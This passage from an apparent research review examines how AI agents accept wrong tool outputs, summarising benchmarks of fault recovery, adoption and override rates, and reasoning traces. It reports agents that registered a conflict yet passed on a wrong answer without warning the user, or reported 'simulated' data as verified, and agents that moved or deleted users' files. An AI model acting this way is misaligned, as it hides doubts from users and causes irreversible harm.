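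The measured effect depends heavily on how a researcher scores the answers. A panel of three language models judged the same 1,085 pairs and put the increase at only 2.5 points. The judges compared each answer with a short description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't give the correct temperature. They marked about two thirds of the answers wrong in both conditions and so missed most of the change. A simple word-matching test showed a decrease, because a forecast for the wrong city still contains many of the expected words. Earlier versions of Gurram's paper used these methods and reported a propagation probability of about 0.62, which Gurram has since withdrawn.

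### Recovering from a fault

Gurram's faults were all silent, and a second call would have avoided them. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested a wider range with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools for purposes such as travel, shopping and office work. Nine models attempted each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault, which were either loud or silent and either temporary or permanent. A temporary fault affected only the first call, so repeating the call fixed it. A permanent fault required the model to use another tool or, if there was none, to stop.

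Zhu and colleagues scored recovery separately from task success. Their recovery rate is the share of runs that dealt with the fault in one of these ways, out of all runs that encountered it. The averages below come from runs whose prompts included a warning that tools might fail and instructions for recovering.

| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

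The gap in the first column is striking because the remedy, trying again, is the same in both cases. Agents usually try again after seeing an error message but usually don't after receiving a plausible wrong value. The gap is smaller for permanent faults, mostly because agents recover poorly from those even when they see an error message.

The agents did much worse without a prompt warning them of faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of tasks when nothing went wrong, 49 percent with a temporary loud fault and just under 6 percent with a temporary silent one. The warning raised the last figure to about 28 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more, from about 7 to 43 percent. These models could therefore recover from some silent errors that they otherwise accepted, though the warning was an unusually good hint because the test contained so many faults.

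Agents recovered best when the task offered one simple substitute for the failed tool. They did worse as tasks became longer and more complex, from an average of about five calls for the simplest tasks to eleven for the most complex. The decline is consistent with errors accumulating over a run, but the most complex tasks could also contain a separate fault in each branch, so their poor results reflect more faults as well as more steps.

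Zhu and colleagues also asked whether larger models recover better. They fitted straight lines to the results of six open-weight models and found that for every tenfold increase in parameters (a model's adjustable values), success on fault-free tasks rose by 17.85 percentage points but recovery rose by only 4.88. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that may need its own training.

Six models are few for such a claim, and they differed in more than size. Three Qwen models, with 27, 35 and 397 billion parameters, all completed about 42 percent of the fault-free tasks with the standard prompt. Much of the 17.85 points must therefore come from differences between developers. The slow improvement in recovery may be real, but the ratio between the two slopes, 3.66, doesn't reliably predict what a larger model would do.

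### When compounding is only one explanation

Researchers often attribute poor results on long tasks to compounding, the build-up of small errors from step to step. Narasimhan offers this explanation for the performance of agents on the code-analysis tasks described earlier. The study compared three ways of using a model: having it write the query directly, having it fill in a structured form that ordinary code turned into a query, and having it work as an agent that called analysis tools for up to ten steps before answering.

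The agent did worst. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the larger of two Qwen models in the study, it got 25.0 percent of runs right, compared with 43.3 percent for direct queries and 58.3 percent for the form. It took 4.8 steps on average. If each step were right 90 percent of the time and nothing corrected an error (a = 1 and b = 0.1 in the recursion), about 59 percent of five-step runs would succeed (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). For compounding alone to reduce success to 25 percent, each step would have to be right only about 75 percent of the time.

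That is possible, but Narasimhan didn't measure accuracy at each step and notes that the experiment didn't isolate compounding. Several other things could have lowered the score:

- None of the three methods ever solved six of the 20 tasks. These account for 18 of the agent's 60 runs, and on the rest it was right 36 percent of the time.
- Eight runs reached the ten-step limit without an answer.
- The agent sometimes received a correct result from a tool and misreported it in its final answer.
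- The scoring compared the agent's written answer with the output of a query, which is a less exact test than comparing two outputs. Giving credit for partial matches raised the score from 25 to 35 percent.

The results from the smaller models don't settle the question either. These models averaged only about three steps, which leaves less room for errors to build up, yet they got just 15 percent of runs right. They were also weaker, and Narasimhan observed that they often stopped before gathering enough information. A better test would change or correct one intermediate result and leave the rest of the run alone, much as Gurram did with the first call.

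### The folder that wasn't there

In real use, an agent can do lasting damage by building on a step that failed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* concerns Gemini CLI, a Google coding assistant that runs commands on the user's computer. In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, reported that the agent's command to create a folder had failed, and that it had then moved his files as if the folder existed.

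According to the news site Slashdot, each move renamed the file to the missing folder's name and overwrote the previous file, so only the last one survived. The moves would have been harmless if the folder had existed.

The first failure may not have been silent. The agent told Gupta in its closing message that the command "likely failed silently", but it was guessing after the files had gone. The database describes the agent as misinterpreting a failed command, so there may have been an error message that the agent misread. Some similar losses involve no failed tool. In July 2026 OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), discussed a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often, the model had tried to redefine the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder and had deleted the folder by mistake.

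In Gupta's case, the agent eventually discovered the error and tried to reverse the moves, but failed. Once an agent overwrites a file that has no backup, the error is certain to survive the next step, however good the agent is at noticing mistakes.

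## How often do agents accept wrong results?

A wrong result can't spread if the agent rejects it when the tool returns it. Researchers measure how often agents reject wrong results by planting some in a tool's output and checking whether they appear in the agents' answers.

### A calculator with altered digits

In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested five models on 300 arithmetic problems, each with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). The prompt gave the problem and a result labelled as a calculator's output. In the faulty version, the researchers replaced a digit, inserted or removed digits, or flipped the sign. A problem whose answer is 25 might come with 21, 205 or −25.

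| Model | Best score without a calculator | Score with the faulty calculator | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 22.7% | −62.6 |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 16.0% | −47.3 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 56.7% | −20.6 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 76.0% | −13.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 83.7% | −6.6 |

The comparison slightly favors the unaided models, because four of their five scores come from a prompt with five worked examples, which the calculator prompt lacked. But even compared with a prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 lost 57 points with the calculator and GPT-4 lost 13. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 handled flipped signs well, which accounts for some of their lead over the other three models.

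Accuracy only indirectly measures how often models accept a tool's errors. A model that rejects a tool's wrong answer of 205 and then miscalculates the answer as 24 gets the same score as one that copies 205. Sun and colleagues saw a lot of copying, but their accuracy scores don't separate copied errors from the models' own mistakes.

### Planting errors in three tools

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues directly counted the errors that models copied from tools. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several open-weight models, on three kinds of task, each with a different tool.

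With a search engine, the models answered 418 factual questions. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer, which could be:

- **plausible:** a real value that was once correct or is easy to confuse with the correct one, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor
- **invented:** a made-up name, such as Teslan Fengrave, or an absurd number, such as 54543 for the year 1971
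- **unrelated:** the correct answer to some other question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name

The models could search any number of times, but new searches returned more edited results. The editing also removed the correct answer, even from web addresses, so no page contradicted the planted answer.

The models summarised papers and novels with the help of a sub-agent, three at a time from a pool of 45. The sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary of each document, in which the researchers had either replaced a main claim with a false one or added a false claim to the true ones. One summary contained the false claim that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on convolution instead of attention.

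With a code executor, the models solved 300 single-operation arithmetic problems. Software altered every number that their programs printed. If o is the correct output, the model received

o′ = s · o · r or o′ = s · o / r, where r = 1 + p/100

The sign s is 1 or −1, so half of the results had the wrong sign. The researchers drew p from 1 to 100 for smaller errors and from 101 to 10,000 for larger ones. With p = 7.35, the formula can produce the café's faulty total, since dividing 876 by 1.0735 and keeping the sign gives about 816. Each problem kept the same r and s, so running the program again gave the same wrong number.

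Yang and colleagues then calculated two rates:

adoption rate = runs whose final answer uses the planted content / runs in which that content reached the agent

override rate = the same fraction, for questions the model answers correctly without a tool

The code figures depart slightly from the first definition. They include runs in which the model never called the tool, so they may be a little low. A rule-based program graded the arithmetic, and a language model judged the other answers. The language model's verdicts on adoption matched human annotators' for 98.5 percent of 200 search answers and 94.4 percent of 126 summaries.

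### Adoption and override rates

The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Planted error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search engine | invented answer | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search engine | unrelated answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | false claim replaces a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
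| Code executor | smaller error | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | larger error | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The models adopted about two thirds of the plausible search errors. Even on questions they could answer on their own, they adopted more than half. They rarely warned the user when they did. The sub-agent figures are the least certain because they come from only 45 documents. The 26.8 percent override rate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 14.9 to 40.7 percent.

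Less plausible errors got through less often. The models accepted invented answers, such as "Teslan Fengrave" for the name of a chancellor, almost three times as often as unrelated ones. This suggests that an answer's fit with the question matters more than whether it names something real. In arithmetic, errors that changed the answer by a factor of at least two still ended up in almost a quarter of the final answers.

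Models differed widely, and a model that resisted one faulty tool didn't necessarily resist another. Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9 percent of the smaller arithmetic errors but 67.7 percent of the plausible search errors. Even Gemini 3.7 Flash, which adopted the fewest plausible search errors, adopted 41.1 percent of them. GPT-5.4 nano got 93.6 percent of the arithmetic right by itself but adopted the faulty result on 60.2 percent of the problems it could solve. Two Qwen models did better when they reasoned before answering. The larger one adopted 19.2 percent of the smaller arithmetic errors with reasoning and 37.9 percent without it.

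Yang and colleagues also tested four models they class as frontier on the plausible search errors, using 90 of the questions and one run for each. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Override rate | Adoption rate | Questions where the planted answer reached the model | Adopted, as a share of all 90 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5% | 52.0% | 83.3% | 43% |
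| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.3% | 59.3% | 60.0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0% | 49.2% | 72.2% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 34.9% | 48.9% | 100% | 49% |

All four models adopted roughly half of the planted answers that reached them. Their override rates are lower than the 14-model average, but 90 questions are too few to rank them. The interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, runs from 13.6 to 54.5 percent.

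An adoption rate also leaves out the runs in which the error never reached the model, for example because the model answered without searching. Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest adoption rate of the four models and Grok 4.6 has the lowest. Over all 90 questions, though, Grok 4.6 gave the planted answer more often than Claude Sonnet 5, because the planted answer reached Grok 4.6 every time.

### Which errors get through

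The search questions were labeled by how quickly their answers change. Adoption of plausible errors rose from 59.7 percent for facts that never change to 76.6 percent for fast-changing ones. Relying on a search result over a model's memory is reasonable for questions such as who holds an office today. But the override rate barely changed across the same range, from 53.9 to 56.1 percent. All 14 models initially answered correctly that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after a search.

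The documents showed a clearer pattern. The adoption rate was 24.0 percent for well-known papers published before the models' training ended, 40.8 percent for novels, and 55.4 percent for papers too recent for any of the models to have seen. The override rate rose in the same order, from 18.8 to 49.4 percent.

In arithmetic, how often the models adopted wrong results depended on the operation and the sign of the result. They adopted 13.0 percent of the smaller errors in addition, 42.7 percent in multiplication and 57.1 percent in logarithms. They adopted 56.3 percent of the results with the correct sign but only 14.7 percent of those with the wrong sign.

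Powers show the effect of the sign well. Half of the planted results were negative, which was impossible because all the bases were positive. Eight of the 14 models adopted between 45 and 50 percent of the planted results. A model that accepted every positive result and rejected every negative one would adopt about the same share.

The café's $816 is a multiplication error with the correct sign. The models adopted 64.4 percent of such errors, but most of the test problems were harder to check by eye than 24 × 36.50, because they used numbers up to 1,000 with up to three decimal places.

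### Harder tasks and two faulty tools

Single facts and single operations are easier than the tasks people usually give agents, so Yang and colleagues repeated the test on three harder sets of questions, using only plausible or smaller errors.

| Task | Tool | Models | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need two to four linked facts | search engine | 3 | 58.9% | 47.3% |
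| Multiple-choice questions on long documents | sub-agent | 7 | 94.7% | 91.9% |
| Word problems with large numbers | code executor | 7 | 21.5% | 21.4% |

The 91.9 percent override rate is the highest in the study, but it is weak evidence of bad judgement. The agent hadn't read the document, and each question had four options, so some of its correct unaided answers must have been lucky guesses. The result does show how completely one false sentence in a report can determine the agent's answer.

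Models adopted a smaller share of the errors in the word problems than in the bare arithmetic, even though the word problems had no flipped signs, which should have made the errors harder to spot. However, the seven models tested on word problems were a different mix. The two Gemma models adopted about 2 percent of the errors, while DeepSeek V4 Flash adopted 36.4 percent.

Another test required six models to use two tools in a row. They had to look up a literary fact with a search engine or a sub-agent, find the matching value in a table, and use a code executor to do a calculation with that value. When both tools returned correct results, the models' accuracy was 98.4 percent with search and 98.8 percent with the sub-agent. When both tools were faulty, it fell to 19.8 and 26.2 percent.

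Those figures are about what we would expect if the models adopted each error independently. In the search version, they adopted 62.6 percent of the wrong facts and 52.7 percent of the wrong calculations. If the two were independent, and the models answered correctly whenever they rejected both errors, their accuracy would be (1 − 0.626) × (1 − 0.527), or about 18 percent. The same calculation for the sub-agent gives about 23 percent. So there is little sign that receiving one wrong result made the models more careful with the other. This is only a rough check, because it multiplies averages and some runs didn't receive both errors.

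### The same number from a tool and from a user

Six of the models also received the planted errors in other ways. In one version, the user supplied the information in the prompt. In another, it appeared in the prompt under a "Context" heading, the way many systems insert retrieved documents.

| Planted content | From the tool | From the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
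| Summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Arithmetic results | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

In arithmetic, the models adopted 40.2 percent of the wrong numbers from the code executor but almost none of the same numbers when they came from a user. The source made little difference for search results and summaries.

The two versions differed in more than the source of the number, so we can't conclude from them that models trust tools far more than people. In the tool version, the model wrote a program, saw its output and could run more code. In the user version, it saw a problem with a number beside it and gave one reply. A model has good reason to believe the output of a correct one-line program it has just written, but it doesn't know how a user arrived at a number.

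The instructions may also have differed. The prompt for the code executor included "Use the tool to solve the problem," while the paper's prompt for arithmetic without a tool included "Solve the problem yourself." Yang and colleagues used their no-tool prompt when the user supplied search results, but they don't state which prompt they used for user-supplied arithmetic. If they used the no-tool prompt, the instruction alone could explain much of the gap.

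Accuracy on correct numbers was about 3 points lower when the number came from the user, which suggests that the models were redoing the calculation and sometimes getting it wrong. They couldn't recalculate facts or summaries, which may be why the source mattered so little for those.

### Is it wrong to follow a tool?

Tools are usually right, so an agent that follows them usually will be too. Suppose a model gets 85 percent of its arithmetic right alone, its code executor is right 99 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 16 percent of problems, and the tool will be right in about 94 percent of those disagreements. Siding with the tool is therefore a good policy, but a test full of planted errors includes only the cases in which that policy fails.

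The override rate addresses part of this objection because it excludes questions on which the model had no better answer. The rest of the objection stands, because the researchers identify the model's correct answers using information the model doesn't have.

Trusting a reliable tool is harder to defend when its result is visibly wrong. On problems that the models could solve alone, they adopted 15.5 percent of the smaller errors with a flipped sign and 22.7 percent of the larger errors. Even if a tool is right 99 percent of the time, a model should be less than 99 percent confident in its result when it returns a negative value for a power of a positive number. The 53.9 percent override rate for facts that never change is also hard to excuse, since the search engine couldn't have had newer information. Even so, a careful person might change their answer if every page on the subject said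 Albert II.

An agent could reduce its override rate to zero by ignoring its tools. A fair test therefore also has to count how often the agent follows a tool that is right. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, built one from 542 factual questions. They first asked each model for its own answer, insisting on a best guess. They then asked the question again with a tool result in the prompt, either correct or wrong but plausible. This gives four cases:

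| Own answer | Tool result | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | give that answer |
| right | wrong | keep its own answer |
| wrong | right | follow the tool |
| wrong | wrong | reject both, point out the conflict and give no answer |

No fixed preference succeeds in all four cases. For example, when asked who played Colonel Sherman T. Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*, a model correctly answered Harry Morgan, then switched to McLean Stevenson when the tool returned that name. Stevenson played a different commanding officer.

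| Model | Kept its correct answer against a wrong result | Followed a correct result | Repeated a wrong result when its own answer was also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% |

These models follow tools whether or not the tools are right. The last two columns differ by only 6 to 15 points. A model that can't tell whether a result is correct has to treat correct and incorrect results alike, which might explain the last column. It doesn't explain the first, where the model had just produced the correct answer and gave it up at least four times in five. Some of those correct answers will have been uncertain, though, because the prompt didn't let the model say it didn't know.

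The four models are small and old, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Varlamov and colleagues also ran a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model once. It kept 21 percent of its correct answers and followed 96 percent of correct results, but also repeated 85 percent of wrong results when its own answer was wrong. One run of one larger model is little evidence about the effect of scale, and none about current commercial models. The frontier models that Yang and colleagues tested seem to have done much better, with override rates of 33 to 40 percent, though on different questions and with live tool calls.

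The exact figures also depend on the prompt. Across three wordings of the instructions, the share of correct answers that a model kept varied by 7 to 15 percentage points. Qwen2.5 ranked first of the four models with one wording and last with another. When the same wrong value was presented as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen2.5 followed it 35 points less often and Llama 11 points less often. The other models showed no clear change. But in Yang and colleagues' search test, the context heading slightly raised adoption. Neither study supports a general rule that models follow tool results more often than retrieved text.

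### People with a lying calculator

People accept wrong results from tools too. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave American undergraduates an on-screen calculator that showed wrong answers to certain calculations. They counted a student as suspicious if the student reported a problem, overrode the answer or rechecked the calculation.

Many students weren't suspicious even of absurd results. Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* reports that 47 percent showed no suspicion when the calculator gave 114 as the age in 1994 of a woman born in 1945. CSIRO's *Do you trust your calculator too much* describes a test of 120 students in which only about one in five noticed anything wrong, and four students said at the end that they suspected the calculator.

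Students noticed more errors if they had better number skills, or if the problem had a concrete setting rather than being a bare equation. A reward for good performance made them more accurate overall but no more suspicious. The Conversation's *Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you* defends the students on the grounds that people have no reason to suspect a calculator and that checking every tool would take too much time and energy. The same defence applies to agents, although a second calculation takes a program much less time and energy than it takes a student.

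We can't tell from these percentages whether people or agents are more gullible, because students and agents were scored differently. A student who rechecked the sum and then copied the wrong answer counted as suspicious, but an agent that did the same would count as having adopted the error.

### From planted errors to everyday ones

An adoption rate isn't the share of an agent's answers that are wrong because of a tool. For that, one also needs to know how often the tool fails:

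share of calls that end in an adopted error = (1 − tool reliability) × adoption rate

If 2 percent of searches (a made-up figure) led to a plausible wrong answer and agents adopted 68 percent of those answers, about 1.4 percent of searches would end in an adopted error. Researchers can't use planted errors to estimate how often searches go wrong, but they can use them to estimate the adoption rate without waiting for rare failures, and they know for certain that the planted results are wrong.

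That estimate holds only for errors like the planted ones. In an early version of MemToC, software chose many of the wrong answers. When human annotators replaced 271 of 276 such answers with more believable ones, all five models repeated wrong results 15 to 22 points more often. After later revisions, the 70-billion-parameter model kept 21.3 percent of its correct answers, down from 83.7 percent.

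One alternative is to copy the faults that agents meet in practice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, used logs of real interactions to identify types of fault such as failed calls, cut-off responses, wrong facts and irrelevant text. They added these to existing benchmarks and tested two dozen models. On τ²-bench, which involves conversations with a simulated user, every model's task completion rate fell by between 13 and 31 percentage points. GPT-5.2's rate, for example, fell from 81 to 61 percent.

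These losses don't measure everyday performance either. A language model wrote the faults, and the researchers tuned its instructions so that the faults would lower a strong agent's performance as much as possible while leaving the tasks solvable. The benchmark also mixes loud and silent errors and scores only task success, so it doesn't show how often the models accepted false results.

Real errors could be easier to catch than planted ones. A search for the German chancellor normally returns at least some pages with the right name, but Yang and colleagues removed that name from all of them. A real calculator is also very unlikely to get every number wrong by the same factor.

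But the most common real errors may be harder to catch. The planted errors in these experiments were unrelated to the model's own mistakes, so a model that knew the answer had good reason to object. When the café's agent misread "a quarter of the boxes" in the decaf order, the solver's answer fit that misreading. If the agent had worked out the answer itself, it would probably have got the same result, and comparing the two would only have made it more confident.

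## Do agents notice that a result is wrong?

An agent that reports the calculator's wrong answer of $816 may never have suspected an error, or it may have worked out $876 in its own reasoning and reported the calculator's figure anyway. Both cases count equally toward the adoption rate, but they need different remedies.

A single accuracy score mixes at least four questions:

- Did the agent register a problem, for example by remarking that 816 looks low for 24 boxes?
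- Did it change its plan, perhaps by multiplying the numbers itself?
- Did the task end in the right state, with the café paying $876?
- Did the agent tell the owner that something was wrong with the calculator?

Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an agent that didn't notice the wrong result might still pay the right amount because it read the total off the invoice.

Researchers sometimes infer whether agents notice errors from whether they recover from them. Zhu and colleagues concluded from low recovery after silent faults that agents lack "anomaly awareness", but they didn't measure noticing separately. The inference is reasonable for temporary faults, because retrying fixes both loud and silent ones. It is weaker for permanent faults, because an agent could notice the wrong value and still fail to find another tool.

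### One fault per run

Kraishan measured separately whether agents noticed a fault, whether they changed their plans, and the end state of each run. Agents worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a car's controls, and software planted at most one fault in each run. Six models, grouped in three pairs, made 1,920 runs. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies, and a model from the same family that doesn't. Kraishan left out 226 runs in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

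To score noticing, a language model judged whether the agent had treated a result as a problem. The model was given one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, but was not told whether there had been a fault. Its verdicts matched Kraishan's in 86 percent of 92 runs.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
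| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value (silent) | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents reacted to the three loud faults in 91.3 percent of runs overall. The rates for the three faults are almost identical even though the faults call for different responses, probably because an agent only has to read the error message to notice them. To notice a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else. For example, it might see that a car's fuel level exceeds the size of the tank, or that a list has lost an item since the previous call.

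Timing doesn't explain the gap, since timeouts and wrong values typically occurred at the same step. But the 58.8 percent figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 46 to 71 percent, because there were only 24 tasks.

### Complaints when nothing is wrong

Agents also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of fault-free runs, after a call that had succeeded. This matters because an agent that objected to every result would score 100 percent on noticing but be useless. It also means that agents would have made some of their complaints about wrong values even if the values had been right.

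A rough correction assumes that 26.8 percent of the runs with a wrong value would have included a complaint even without the fault. The fault added 32 points, so it prompted a complaint in about 44 percent of the remaining runs (32/73.2). The same calculation for loud faults gives 88 percent. After the correction, agents react to loud faults twice as often as to silent ones, compared with about one and a half times as often in the raw figures.

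The correction assumes that agents complain needlessly at the same rate in runs with and without a fault. Kraishan scored the fault-free runs at their midpoint, but wrong values usually arrived at the second step, so the two rates may not match exactly.

### What counts as recovery

Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in exactly the same state as a fault-free run of the same task by the same model. This avoids blaming the fault when a model can't do the task anyway. But agents vary from run to run, and two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. This rate was 84.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning and 41.7 percent for three of the other models.

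Timeouts lowered agreement by about 4 points, to 59.6 percent. That drop is within ordinary variation, so the figure doesn't mean that timeouts ruined the other 40 percent of runs. Only a missing tool clearly did harm, lowering agreement by 23 points.

Wrong values also left the environment's end state mostly unchanged, but this measure leaves out what the agent tells the user. If the café owner only asks for the invoice total, an agent that answers $816 changes nothing in the café's records, so its run can count as recovered.

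Agents may be more likely to recover from a fault when they notice it, but the evidence is weak. They recovered in 55.6 percent of the runs in which they noticed the fault and 55.7 percent of those in which they didn't. Those rates are hard to compare because the two groups contained different kinds of fault. Agents nearly always noticed a missing tool, which was hard to recover from, and often overlooked a wrong value, which rarely altered the end state. Among runs with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. When Kraishan also accounted for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3, and a ratio that small could be due to chance.

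### Do reasoning models notice less?

Kraishan compared each reasoning model with its sibling on the same tasks and faults. The table gives the reasoning model's rate minus the sibling's, in percentage points.

| Model family | Noticed the fault | Changed its next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
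| All pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

Reasoning models noticed fewer faults but changed their next action more often, and they recovered about equally often. The pattern is clear only for Qwen3, and three pairs can't establish a general rule. Kraishan suggests that the extra reasoning helps a model more with thinking of another action than with checking a value.

The scoring may also have produced part of the pattern. Agents were counted as noticing an error only if they said so, so a model that spotted an error, said nothing and made a better call would count as changing its plan without noticing. The measure of replanning is also crude, because it is based only on whether the next call used a different tool or different arguments. An agent got no credit for sensibly repeating the same call after a timeout, but it did get credit for going on to the next step of the task after a silent error,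 even if it had noticed nothing.

Written reasoning looked more useful in another experiment. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) planted faults in the files, databases and web services that four agents used, then repeated the test without letting the agents reason in writing. Without it, the share of runs that ended in a wrong answer stated as fact rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent, with an increase for every agent. The share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5 percent, so written reasoning didn't help these agents complete more tasks, but it made them more likely to admit failure or give no answer when they failed.

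The two results are compatible because Kaynar and colleagues compared written reasoning with none, while Kraishan compared more reasoning with less. Kraishan told all the models to work step by step, so the sibling models could reason in writing too. Both experiments found little effect on how often agents completed the task.

### What agents write before the wrong answer

The number of tool calls is another indication of whether agents suspect a result. In the search and arithmetic tests described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that models often made more calls when the results were wrong than when they were right, and nearly every model did so with the code executor. The models may have been checking, but running the same program again returned the same wrong number.

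In a study by Kaynar and colleagues, agents that received incomplete or garbled data from a tool repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. The researchers conclude that the agents accepted the data as valid. That probably goes too far, because an agent that notices bad data can also switch tools or report the problem, and only 27.8 percent of the 554 runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact.

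The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues took runs in which a model had adopted a plausible search error or a smaller arithmetic error, and had another model read the reasoning attached to the final answer. The table gives the share of these runs in which the reasoning mentioned a conflict involving the tool's result, and the share in which it mentioned the correct value.

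| Model | Text available | Search: conflict | Search: correct value | Arithmetic: conflict | Arithmetic: correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | full reasoning | 49.9% | 17.6% | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | full reasoning | 59.3% | 28.5% | 96.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | summary | 9.4% | 5.8% | 13.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | summary | 14.6% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 0.8% |

Qwen3-30B gave the tool's wrong number in 355 arithmetic runs, and in 259 of them its reasoning contained the correct answer. A model is unlikely to write the correct answer to three decimal places by accident, so in most of these runs it had probably calculated the answer itself.

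OpenAI's interface returns only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a doubt that the model considered and dismissed. The low GPT figures therefore don't show that those models noticed wrong results less often. The arithmetic percentages for two Gemini models are based on only three runs for one and five for the other, because few of their runs had summaries available.

These figures also lack a baseline like Kraishan's. They cover only runs in which a model adopted a planted error, so we can't tell how often the same models mention a conflict when the result is correct, or how often they mention one and then reject a wrong result. The label was broad enough to include remarks about rounding and formatting.

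A model can also notice a conflict without concluding that the tool is wrong. If it gets 876 in its reasoning and the code executor then returns 816, it may still accept the executor's answer, since the executor is usually right. In that case the model has misjudged how far to trust the tool.

### Few warnings to the user

Keeping the conflict from the user is harder to excuse. Qwen3-30B mentioned a conflict in 312 of the 355 arithmetic runs but warned the user in none of them. Qwen3-235B mentioned one in 166 of 173 runs and warned the user in 12.

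The 14 models warned users in 4.2 percent of the answers that adopted a planted search or arithmetic error. Muse Glimmer gave two thirds of those warnings, and the rate for the other 13 models was 1.5 percent. When Muse Glimmer adopted a search error, it warned the user about half the time, but it gave no warning in any of the 37 answers with an adopted arithmetic error that the researchers could assess. Its search answers show that a model can give a wrong answer and still tell the user that the evidence is doubtful, which at least gives the user a reason to check.

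Agents also fail to act on evidence of errors that nobody planted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Most of the errors were the agents' own rather than a tool's. In 68 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did change their plans, they typically chose a different next action but kept the false belief.

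We can't estimate from those counts how often agents miss such evidence in general, because the sample contains only failed runs. It excludes runs that an agent rescued by using the evidence. Wang and colleagues also haven't checked how well the annotations agree with human ones.

### A signal inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of an error in a model's internal activity. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) describes a linear probe as a lightweight classifier that researchers train on these states while leaving the model itself unchanged. For detecting wrong results, the probe computes

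p(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training determines w and b, and the function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

Yang and colleagues trained probes on three models in the arithmetic test to distinguish wrong tool results from correct ones. They used the hidden state just after the first tool result, before the model wrote anything more, and included only runs in which the model accepted the number. The probes separated wrong results from correct ones almost perfectly, with AUROC scores of 0.993, 0.997 and 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen wrong result higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

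This doesn't establish that the models knew which results were wrong. The probes may have picked up simpler differences:

- Altered numbers may have had extra digits. Dividing 876 by 1.0735 gives 816.0224 to four decimal places, so the wrong total has decimals that the correct one lacks unless the software rounds it.
- Some of the wrong results had a flipped sign, which gave them away in the powers, logarithms and remainders because every correct answer there was positive.
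- The two groups contained different mixes of problems. Gemma 4 31B adopted none of the smaller errors in addition or remainders, so a probe that recognised those operations would already have a useful clue.

Yang and colleagues kept all runs of the same problem together when they split the data for training and testing. This stopped the probe from memorising individual problems but didn't remove these cues, and they report no test that rules them out.

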